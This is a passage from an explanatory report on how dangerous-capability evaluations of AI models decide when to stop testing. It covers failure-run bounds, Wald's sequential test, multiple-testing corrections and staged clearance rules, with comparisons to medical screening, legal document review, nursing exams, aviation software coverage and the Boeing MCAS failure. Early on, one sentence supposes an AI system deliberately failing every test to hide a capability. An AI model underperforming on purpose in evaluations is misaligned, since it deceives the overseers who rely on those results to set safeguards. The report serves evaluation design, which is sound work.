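P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrated from y* to T

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal the crossing, so more testing below the threshold doesn't help.

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. With constant rates, the weaker set has just under a 0.1 chance of missing the crossing by the time systems reach level 10. They then reduce both rates to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of resources for harder tests. The chance of a miss is then about 0.1 for the stronger set and 0.4 for the weaker one.

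Initial rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. The stronger set usually detects the crossing between levels 5 and 6, before its rate drops, while the weaker set depends more on the poorly tested levels above. If the threshold is above the drop, both sets have more than an 80% chance of missing it.

A staged pipeline can create the same drop if only its later stages can detect severe capabilities and most models never reach those stages. Concentrating on severe capabilities also leaves a gap. When Bova and colleagues reversed the high and low rates, the tests badly underestimated systems approaching the threshold and detected the crossing about one time step later (danger rose one level per step). With no tests around the threshold, the chance of detection stayed at zero until systems reached the next tested level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near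 the current frontier and tests of more severe capabilities.

The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. Because the model has only one scale, it can't represent an AI system that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology, so it can't show what happens when a criterion is missing. It also assumes that a miss at one level doesn't change the chance of a miss at another. If an AI system deliberately fails every test, adding more tests would help much less than the formula predicts.

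## Deciding when a result is clear enough to stop

Every stage needs a rule for when to stop. When a model can attempt a test many times, the rule usually depends on how often the model succeeds. The simplest case is a model that never succeeds.

### What a run of failures proves

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is:

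(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 5% success rate would fail 59 times in a row only 4.8% of the time. An evaluator who sees 59 straight failures can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 5%. It takes 299 failures to put the rate below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. In general, after n failures and no successes, the highest plausible rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This works out at 26% after ten failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, uses the same formula to set an upper limit on the failure rate of a robot that has not yet failed. The limit is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

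The 95% means that an evaluator who always follows this rule will wrongly clear at most 5% of the models whose rate is at or above the limit. The share of cleared models that are dangerous also depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous.

Somebody has to choose how low a bound must be, preferably before seeing the result. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, checked its own method for false detections and found none in 20 components. It reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-detection rate and accepted it because it had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, though the same result would have failed a tolerance of 10%.

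The attempts also have to be independent, and benchmark questions often aren't, because people write many of them from the same templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If the questions come in families of m, and answers within a family have correlation ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

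n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If tasks come in families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, 299 failures count as about 157 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Repeating the same task can raise the limit much more. If a model attempts ten tasks 30 times each, and either always or never succeeds at a given task, its 300 failures count as ten and the limit is 26%.

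Kaur gives a similar warning about red-teaming. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial would have to start fresh, with another expert or at least with no information carried over from the first.

A run of failures also proves little if the test is too hard or the elicitation too weak. Kaur recommends running the same test on a model known to have the capability, as a positive control. If that model also fails 59 times in a row, Tern's 59 failures are no evidence that Tern lacks the capability. Kaur finds that developers often have suitable models but almost never report how often the test detects the capability in them.

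### Which tasks the bound covers

A bound from 299 failures applies to the model's average success rate across the kinds of task in the test, weighted by how often the evaluator sampled each kind. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. An evaluator can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but can't extend that prediction to real attacks, which aren't drawn from it.

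A model can have a dangerous capability even when the bound on its average success rate is correct. Suppose one task in 200 involves industrial equipment, and a model always succeeds at those tasks and fails at everything else. Its average success rate is 0.5%, which is within a bound of 1%. A random sample of 299 tasks has a 22% chance of including none that involve industrial equipment. If the evaluator never wrote any such tasks, running more attempts would not reveal the capability.

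Tasks with several steps need a further calculation, because an attacker can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which Phuong and colleagues started two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models at each of four points in a task. Each model failed all ten unaided runs from each point. Ten failures at one step are weak evidence that a model can't do that step, but it has to get through all four, so its chance of completing the task is the product of the small chances at each step, which is much smaller.

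According to the reanalysis, a model that has to start over after every failure could make 185 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, that number falls to 10. Attackers can often save their work, so the second figure may be more relevant.

Both figures assume that there is no other route to the goal, and that the model's chance of success at each step of a real attempt is never higher than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. The second assumption fails if the steps share a hidden cause. For instance, if one software setting determines whether the steps all succeed or all fail, completing four steps is no harder than completing one.

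### Wald's sequential test

The zero-success rule can fail a model that succeeds only 1% of the time, which may be an acceptable rate. Such a model has just a 55% chance of getting through 59 attempts without a success. The evaluator needs a way to clear it despite an occasional success, without always running a large fixed number of attempts.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s for quality control. His sequential probability ratio test compares two possible success rates after every attempt. Suppose an evaluator considers a rate of 5% dangerous and 1% acceptable, and will tolerate a 5% chance of error in each direction. The test then works like this:

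1. Start with a ratio of 1, which favours neither rate.
2. After each failure, multiply the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, because a failure is slightly less likely from the dangerous model.
3. After each success, multiply it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, because a success is five times as likely from the dangerous model.
4. Clear the model if the ratio falls to 1/19, and escalate it if the ratio reaches 19. Otherwise, make another attempt.

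With a tolerated rate of 5% for each kind of error, the limits on the ratio are 19 (0.95/0.05) and 1/19. With no successes, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 72 failures. Each success raises the number of failures needed by about 39.

| Successes so far | Total failures needed to clear | When the latest success causes escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | |
| 1 | 111 | Never |
| 2 | 150 | Within the first 8 attempts |
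| 3 | 189 | Within the first 48 attempts |
| 4 | 228 | Within the first 88 attempts |

A fixed-length test with the same two error limits needs 181 attempts and clears the model if at most four succeed. Wald's test takes 72 attempts for a model that never succeeds, and roughly 110 on average for one that succeeds 1% of the time.

The number of attempts needed depends mainly on how far apart the two rates are. Choosing 0.5% over 1% with the same error limits takes 585 consecutive failures. Kaur, by contrast, imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Two independent failed campaigns would then be enough to clear a model. These rates are only illustrative, but an expensive test with few trials can still be useful if its success rate is much higher against dangerous models than against acceptable ones.

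The evaluator can also adjust the limits to how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's analysis, an evaluator who starts with even odds and considers a false clearance 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should clear a model only when the ratio falls to 1/100. In the 5% and 1% example, this takes 112 failures in a row instead of 72.

This test works poorly for models whose success rates fall between the two rates. A model that succeeds about 2.5% of the time is roughly as likely to be cleared as escalated, and testing it can take a long time. The evaluator therefore needs a maximum number of attempts and a third verdict for models that reach it.

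Wald's test also doesn't suit every threshold. One genuine success is enough if the criterion is that a model can do something at all, but if the criterion is a rate, one success in a long run may even be reassuring. For example, Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts. At 1%, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate.

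*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference) applies Wald's method to dangerous-capability evaluations. It reports that the method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test when the capability is absent, which is close to the saving in the example above. *Physical AI* cites a similar result from robotics, a sequential test for comparing robot policies that saves up to 32%.

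Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also re-examined published evaluations and concluded that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had made too few attempts to rule out the success rates their policy claims implied. Kaur's figures for tests of harmful answers show how large the shortfall can be. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, and a 59% chance of giving none on the 520 of AdvBench.

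### Checking a fixed test too often

An evaluator might try to get the savings of a sequential test by running an ordinary one and looking at the results along the way. This makes false clearances more likely. Any one of the following results puts a model's success rate below 5% at 95% confidence:

- no successes in 59 attempts
- at most one in 93
- at most two in 124
- at most three in 153
- at most four in 181

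Each rule, used alone, wrongly clears a model with a 5% success rate just under 5% of the time. An evaluator who checks at all five points and stops as soon as any rule clears the model will wrongly clear it about 12% of the time, because the model has five chances of an unusually bad run. Wald's limits account for a check after every attempt.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With five checks at 1% each, the first needs 90 straight failures instead of 59. Pocock's method, which is common in clinical trials, applies one stricter standard at every check and is less wasteful because it accounts for the data the checks share.

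A mistake in the division can undo the protection. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026), which tests whether physical models fit their data, examined a rule that allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at the first check, 2.5% at the second, a third of 5% at the next, and so on. These shares exceed 5% in total from the second check onwards, and the rule produced false alarms 8.5% of the time. Even when the correction is right, a test that lets the researcher stop at any time detects fewer real effects at a given sample size than a fixed test planned for that size, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice.

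### Several criteria at once

Testing more criteria also creates more chances for error, but whether this makes a false clearance more likely depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose a model is cleared only if it tests below the limit on all ten criteria, and each test wrongly passes a dangerous model at most 5% of the time. A model that is dangerous on one criterion can be cleared only if the test for that criterion is wrong, so its chance of a false clearance is at most 5%. The other nine tests can't raise that chance, so the overall clearance needs no correction for the number of tests.

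The opposite rule does need one. Suppose an evaluator clears a model as soon as any one of ten bottleneck capabilities appears to be missing. A model that has all ten then has ten chances to be falsely cleared. If the errors are independent, the total risk is about 40%. Adding stages that can each clear a model makes a pipeline less sensitive for the same reason. A report that lists ten separate clearances has the same risk of containing a false one, if all ten capabilities are present and readers rely on every row.

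The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten criteria, each test gets 0.5% instead of 5%. The extra cost is fairly small:

| Success rate to rule out | Straight failures, one criterion | Straight failures for each of ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

Holm's version of the correction is less strict. The evaluator ranks the results from strongest to weakest, holds the strongest to the full Bonferroni standard, and relaxes it a little more for each result after that, stopping at the first result that fails. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) accepts that Holm's method is more powerful but defends Bonferroni's because it is simple, gives a valid interval for every measure, and works with sequential tests. These properties are useful to an evaluator who wants to stop early on some criteria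 and continue on others.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives but misses more real effects. In a simulation with 20 outcomes, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* found that uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 64% of the time when no outcome had a real effect. Bonferroni and Holm corrections reduced this to about 5%. But when three of the outcomes had real effects, the corrected tests detected only about 1.3 of them on average. An evaluator who applied the same correction to escalations would have fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous capabilities. If false clearances are the worse error, it makes more sense to require extra evidence for clearing a model than for escalating it.

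### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Wald's test stops when there is enough evidence to choose between two rates, whereas Optstop, the AISI tool that skips items and attempts, stops when it has measured a score precisely enough. For each group of items, Optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that has a 97% probability of containing the average score under the tool's statistical model. Pilditch set it to stop once this range was narrower than 0.05, so that the estimate was accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. A fallback rule ends the test if the range is still wide but has almost stopped narrowing.

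Across Pilditch's nine settings, these rules would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, with the most removed where scores varied little from item to item. In the setting that stopped after 54 of 2,000 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write only 50 tokens per answer, so it scored poorly throughout. Those trials gave Optstop one answer to each of 54 items, and the remaining trials were unlikely to change the average much.

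The average can be accurate without those items because its precision depends on how many items the evaluator samples and how much their scores vary, and hardly on which items are missing. Suppose a model always succeeds at the five tasks involving one class of flaw in the earlier set of 200 hacking tasks, and fails the rest. Its true average is 2.5%. An evaluator who picks 54 tasks at random has a 20% chance of missing all five. The measured average would then be zero, only 2.5 percentage points too low, but the evaluator would have no evidence that the model can exploit that class of flaw.

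Pilditch's checks on early stopping don't rule this out. The item-by-item comparison of the full and shortened runs includes only items that appear in both, so in that setting it covers 54 items and leaves out the other 146.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine settings triggered this precaution, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of about 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7% without the precaution, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it.

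That separate test used a trigger of 10% instead of the default 1%. At the default, an early estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to trigger the precaution, so the tool might still have stopped early. The estimate was wrong in the safer direction, however. Pilditch also ran simulations without early stopping, in which intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time. An evaluator who clears models based on the upper end of such an interval could therefore be wrong more often than the stated confidence implies.

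When a decision depends on whether a result is above or below a threshold, the goal should be a range that lies entirely on one side of it, not a precise estimate. If the threshold is 10%, a range from 40% to 80% is enough to escalate the model, even though it is wide. A range from 8% to 12% is much narrower but doesn't show which side the result is on.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) offers both kinds of rule. The method, developed at IBM, runs a benchmark in batches and uses Pocock's correction to allow for the repeated checks. On results from 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once the score was precise to within 2.5 points either way cut the evaluation cost by 80%. Another rule stops once a model's score is confidently above or below a chosen threshold, which is closer to what a clearance requires.

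Unlike optstop, this method explicitly corrects for repeated checks, but the evaluators must fix the number of checks in advance. It also assumes that average scores roughly follow a bell curve, which works well for ordinary benchmark scores but badly for rare successes. After 100 attempts with no successes, the usual bell-curve formula gives an interval with no width, as if the rate were certainly zero, whereas the exact upper limit is about 3%. Wald's test or the exact formula is a better choice for a capability that a model rarely shows.

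### A rule with three outcomes

A usable stopping rule has three outcomes: clear, escalate and inconclusive. Without the third, an evaluator who runs out of time has to call a weak result safe or dangerous, and pressure to meet a release date makes "safe" more likely. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision software before use, gives an inconclusive verdict when the interval around a result includes the threshold. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also let an evaluator return "unresolved".

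The success rate below which a developer clears a model should be lower than the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers an argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain capabilities conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety, because better tools may later improve the model. A developer can set the margin by estimating how much the success rate could rise with better elicitation. In AISI's example, a larger token budget might raise it from 5% to 30%, a factor of six. With a threshold of 10%, the developer would clear a model only if it was confident that the measured rate was below about 1.7%, which takes 179 straight failures.

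The margin needs to be larger when an attacker can try repeatedly. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, and the developer wants the chance that at least one succeeds to stay below 10%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,844 test attempts with no successes. A developer who can't run that many should record the result as inconclusive or find a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

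The rule also needs a minimum set of criteria that must run before any clearance. This set should include every criterion that the other early results couldn't settle, even in the best case. Licensing exams that adapt to the candidate often have a minimum length for a similar reason. Before testing starts, the evaluator would:

1. List the minimum set, give each criterion its own group of tasks, and decide how many different tasks each group needs.
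2. Set a threshold, a lower clearance line, a confidence level and a maximum number of attempts for each criterion.
3. Decide when to check the results, and correct for the number of checks.

A criterion is clear when the upper limit on its success rate is below the clearance line. The evaluator escalates the model when the lower limit on any criterion is above the threshold. A criterion that meets neither condition is inconclusive, as is one with no results. The evaluator clears the model only when every criterion in the minimum set is clear.

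Suppose Tern's developer applies this to hacking, with a threshold of 10%, a clearance line of 1.7% and a single check after 200 different tasks per criterion:

| Criterion | Successes | 95% limit on the success rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws in source code | 0 of 200 | At most 1.5% | Clear |
| Moves between machines on a network | 3 of 200 | At most 3.8% | Inconclusive |
| Writes code to exploit a known flaw | 50 of 200 | At least 20% | Escalate |
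| Attacks industrial equipment | Not run | None | Inconclusive |

The third row is enough to escalate Tern, and the developer can do so before finishing the other rows. Tern couldn't have been cleared even if it had failed every task in that row, because its three successes at moving between machines leave too little margin and nobody has tested it on industrial equipment.

The two inconclusive rows, the second and fourth, need different responses. For the second, the developer can run more tasks, up to the maximum set in advance, or send Tern to a stage that measures the same ability better. For the fourth, someone first has to write tasks about industrial equipment, because more attempts at the existing tasks wouldn't help. If the developer can't resolve a row, it can treat the threshold as reached and apply the safeguards.

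A minimum set can be inexpensive when the tests are automated. At AISI's average of about $10 for a long run, 59 attempts at each of ten criteria would cost about $5,900. That would only put each success rate below 5%, with no margin, but all ten criteria would be tested.

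## How other fields find what staged assessments missed

A stopping rule can limit the risk of false clearances in theory, but someone has to examine cleared cases to find out how often they happen. Doctors and lawyers recheck some of the cases an early test ruled out. Exam designers and software engineers set rules about what a test must cover before it can end. Aviation crash investigators have traced a missed danger to an early rating that limited the later analysis.

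### Patients who test negative

A screening programme gives everyone a cheap test and sends those who test positive for a more definitive examination. Few people who test negative get that examination, so doctors find few of the cases the test missed. If they calculate the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) from only the people they examined, the result is too high. Statisticians call this verification bias.

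Suppose 1,000 people take a test, of whom 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. The test flags 80 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors examine everyone it flagged, plus a random tenth of the 830 people it cleared. On average, the results are:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and examined | 80 | 90 |
| Cleared and examined | 2 | 81 |
| Cleared and not examined | 18 | 729 |

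The doctors never see the bottom row. Using only the people they examined, they would calculate the sensitivity as:

80 / (80 + 2) ≈ 98%

To correct this, they can let each cleared person they examined stand for ten, which turns the 2 missed cases into 20:

80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

The bias also makes the test look worse at recognising healthy people. The test clears 90% of all healthy people, but only 81 (47%) of the 171 the doctors examined. The same weighting recovers the 90% figure.

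*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a general version of this correction, the Begg and Greenes method. The method uses the proportions of ill and healthy people among those the doctors examined to estimate how many of the unexamined people are ill and how many are healthy. It also works with several screening tests at once.

The correction depends on how the doctors choose which cleared patients to examine. Suppose they pick the 83 who look most unwell, and 10 turn out to be ill. Multiplying by ten would give 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 44%, even though the test has not changed.

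Even a random sample can mislead when the test missed few cases. In the example, the doctors' sample has about a 12% chance of including none of the 20 ill people the test cleared, which would make the "corrected" sensitivity 100%. If the sample included three of them, the corrected figure would be 73%. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a correction is possible if even one person with a negative result gets the definitive examination, but its simulations show that the standard methods are unreliable when false negatives are rare. Doctors therefore have to examine more cleared patients to measure the sensitivity of a test that misses fewer cases.

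Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. Patients who do badly on an exercise test usually have angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels, but those who do well usually don't.

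Doctors sometimes follow up patients who seem healthy instead of giving them an invasive examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers counted the scan as correct if no sign of a clot appeared during follow-up. This spares patients an invasive procedure, but a clot that cleared up unnoticed would count as a correct negative and make the scan look more accurate than it is.

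### Cancers that appear between screenings

England's breast screening programme uses follow-up on a national scale. It routinely invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. Women whose mammograms look suspicious come back for further tests, and the rest wait for the next invitation. The programme tracks interval cancers, which are invasive cancers diagnosed within three years of a normal result.

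NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports that the breast screening programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* says that interval cancers occur in about 3 of every 1,000 women screened. If both rates held for the same group of women, screening would find about 75% of the cancers diagnosed within three years.

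Not all interval cancers are screening mistakes. For each one, reviewers go back to the woman's earlier mammogram. In 80 of every 100 cases they review, that mammogram was normal. Another 13 were cancers that most screeners would not have detected, and 7 were cancers that most would have.

A more careful reading of the same images could therefore have caught 7 of the 100, or 20 at most. Catching the other 80 would take a different kind of test or a shorter gap between screenings. The review shows whether a stage measured something badly or couldn't have measured it at all, which the overall rate of 3 per 1,000 doesn't show.

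A review can also show which stage went wrong. In the *Breast screening interval cancer review flowchart*, reviewers check whether the woman had an assessment after her last mammogram and, if she did, examine that too. If the mammograms taken at diagnosis aren't available, they have to record the case as unclassifiable.

This kind of audit is slow to set up and produce results. The programme began in 1988, but the first results from individual records collected nationally did not appear until 2011, in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss). Scientist Live's *First UK data on breast cancers that occur between screenings* gives the paper's figures as about 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after screening, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third, so an audit that stopped after one year would have found less than a fifth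 of the three-year total.

Bennett and colleagues had expected a bigger increase in the third year. They suggested that some women may have been screened again early, while others may have noticed symptoms and waited for their next invitation. The cancers of women who waited would be recorded as found by screening when they should have counted as interval cancers, so the audit's interval cancer figures may be somewhat too low.

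### The discard pile in a lawsuit

In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers often use software to rank the documents by likely relevance. They read those near the top and set the rest aside, including any relevant documents that the software ranked low.

The usual check is an elusion test, which ACEDS's *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. Suppose the discard pile contains 100,000 documents. The lawyers check 1,500 of them and find 6 that are relevant, or 0.4%. At that rate, they missed about 400. If they had already found 3,600 relevant documents, their recall, the share of all relevant documents that they found, would be:

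3,600 / (3,600 + 400) = 90%

But six documents are not much evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 150 to 870, so recall could be anywhere from 81% to 96%.

How reassuring the 0.4% rate is depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers found. If they had found only 600 instead of 3,600, missing 400 would put their recall at 60%. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to one of the main document-review programs, describes a fuller check that estimates both recall and the elusion rate. When lawyers review the highest-ranked documents first, this check takes about as much effort as an elusion test near the end of the review, because they have already read most of the high-ranking documents in the sample.

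A recall estimate can also be wrong if it relies on the discard pile alone. In a 2024 study reported by ACEDS, Maura Grossman and four colleagues compared this approach with stratified sampling, which draws from several groups of documents. In five of the comparisons, the discard-pile method gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher, including one where it estimated 94% and the stratified sample gave 65%. All the documents came from a single collection, so the errors may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

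One possible cause is a mistake by the lawyers. Suppose that, besides the 400 relevant documents in the discard pile, there were another 1,000 that lawyers had read and wrongly rejected. These wouldn't be in the discard pile, so sampling it would still suggest a recall of 90%, when the true figure would be 72%. To find this error, someone has to recheck documents that people rejected as well as those that the software ranked too low.

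Very rare relevant documents are a problem for this method, just as rare false negatives are for a medical test. If only 40 of the 100,000 discarded documents were relevant, a sample of 1,500 would have a 55% chance of containing none of them, and those 40 could include the most important documents in the case.

There is also no official standard for a good enough result. Grossman noted in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2021) that no recognised body had set standards for this kind of review or certified a way to validate it. The two sides can therefore agree on the recall and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

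### The shortest possible nursing exam

The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, adapts to each candidate. After every answer, a computer updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and looks for a question they have about a 50% chance of answering correctly. The exam can end once the estimate shows with 95% confidence that the candidate is above or below the passing standard.

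A very strong candidate's result might reach that level of certainty after a couple of dozen questions, but the exam can't end that early. NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) sets a minimum of 85 questions, a maximum of 150, and a time limit of five hours. ATI (2026), a test-preparation company, notes that 15 of the questions are unscored trials of new material. Even the shortest exam therefore has 70 scored questions, including 18 based on case studies.

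The minimum length works together with rules about content. The exam for registered nurses covers eight areas, and each must make up a share of the questions within a set range, such as 13% to 19% for medication and 6% to 12% for psychological and social care. To choose the next question, the computer first picks the area that would bring the exam closest to these targets, then looks for the question that would reveal most about the candidate's ability.

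Both rules are necessary. If the computer chose questions at random and 6% of them were about psychological and social care, an exam of 20 questions would have a 29% chance of including none. With 70 questions, the chance falls to about 1%, and the content rule guards against that. But the content rule couldn't do much in an exam of 20 questions, because 6% of 20 is only about one question.

The computer passes or fails candidates on one overall estimate of ability, so a candidate could get every question on psychological and social care wrong and still pass. Only those who fail get a report on their strengths and weaknesses. A single overall estimate may be acceptable for a general licence, but it would not be enough if each area were a separate safety requirement.

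The exam's rules are stricter about missing coverage than about uncertainty. A candidate who runs out of time before reaching the minimum number of questions fails, however good the answers were. The exam has no inconclusive outcome, so if a candidate reaches the maximum length and the result is still too close to call, the computer drops the 95% rule and passes anyone whose estimated ability is at or above the standard.

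### Conditions that a program never checks

A computer program can skip part of a test without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an alarm should sound if the pressure is high or a valve is stuck. In many programming languages, the computer stops evaluating "A or B" once it finds that A is true, because B can no longer change the answer. Programmers call this short-circuiting. If the pressure is high in every test that sets off the alarm, the tests never show whether a stuck valve would set it off.

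A simple standard called decision coverage requires the tests to turn the alarm both on and off. The last column in this table shows what would happen if the valve check were broken and always reported that the valve was fine:

| Test | Pressure high | Valve stuck | Correct result | Result with a broken valve check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | On | On |
| 2 | No | No | Off | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | On | On |
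| 4 | No | Yes | On | Off |

Tests 1 and 2 satisfy decision coverage and together include both possibilities for the pressure and both for the valve. The broken program still passes both tests, and only test 4 reveals the fault.

Aviation uses a stricter standard called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, explain that the tests must show each condition independently and correctly affecting the outcome. Testers usually show this with two tests that differ in only one condition and have different results. Tests 2 and 4 do this for the valve, and tests 2 and 3 do it for the pressure, so the tester needs three tests. According to Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?*, the current guidance for aviation software, DO-178C, requires MC/DC at the highest level of safety assurance.

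The standard is a compromise, because trying every combination of N conditions takes 2ᴺ tests, which NASA considers impractical in many cases. MC/DC often needs only N + 1. For a decision with ten conditions, that means 11 tests instead of 1,024.

It also works for decisions that mix "and" with "or". The burglar from earlier needed to get into the building and then either crack the safe or persuade an employee to open it. Those three abilities allow eight combinations, but four are enough to show that each ability matters:

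| Gets in | Cracks the safe | Persuades the employee | Steals the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A software tester can switch any of these conditions on or off. An examiner can't do that with the burglar's abilities, but she can imitate some combinations by helping him, for instance by letting him into the building.

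An outsider can check a claim of full coverage for a single program without special tools, using the five steps in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, which NASA published for people who certify aviation software. A report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists short-circuiting among the issues with automated tools.

MC/DC applies only to the conditions in the program. If the programmer forgot about the valve, the alarm would depend on the pressure alone, and two tests would give complete coverage even though the program ignored stuck valves. To find the omission, someone has to compare the program with a list of what it is supposed to do, and that list can be incomplete too.

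### How an early rating limited the analysis of MCAS

Investigators found a failure of this kind in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. When a sensor reported a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

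Engineers assess aircraft safety in stages, as explained in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian authorities' final report on the Lion Air crash. They begin with a functional hazard assessment, which considers what would happen if each function failed or malfunctioned, and rate the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), American accident investigators note that later requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training depend on these ratings.

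Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". According to a passage of the Indonesian report quoted by AirInsight, this meant Boeing didn't have to carry out two more rigorous analyses, which were compulsory only for hazardous and catastrophic ratings. One was failure modes and effects analysis, which works out the consequences of each part failing. The other was fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous event to the failures that could cause it.

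HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing did neither analysis of MCAS for the safety assessment it sent to the FAA. The rating also allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Yet the same early assessment rated a similar malfunction as hazardous during an extreme, high-speed banked turn.

The "major" rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing tested this in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the fault that might cause that movement, so the pilots had only one problem to deal with. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude.

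Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed reaction time as three seconds. The NTSB compared these assumptions with what happened on the two flights that crashed and on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, when another crew had the same problem but landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed.

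Boeing did reconsider the rating once. When it made the original assessment in 2012, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. It ran new simulator tests and kept the rating at "major". Pilots had rated the low-speed problem as only minor, and Boeing considered its earlier high-speed results still valid because the limit there had hardly changed.

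This was a reasonable way to check the effect of a larger movement, but like the original assessment, it didn't test how pilots cope when the movement comes with several alarms at once. More simulator sessions of the same kind would only have given Boeing a more accurate measure of how pilots handle an unexpected stabiliser movement on its own.

The assessment also missed the effect of repeated MCAS commands. If a pilot corrected the stabiliser but the sensor still reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it did this more than 20 times in about six minutes. The FAA (2022) later treated these repeated commands as a separate safety issue from the reliance on one sensor and from how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

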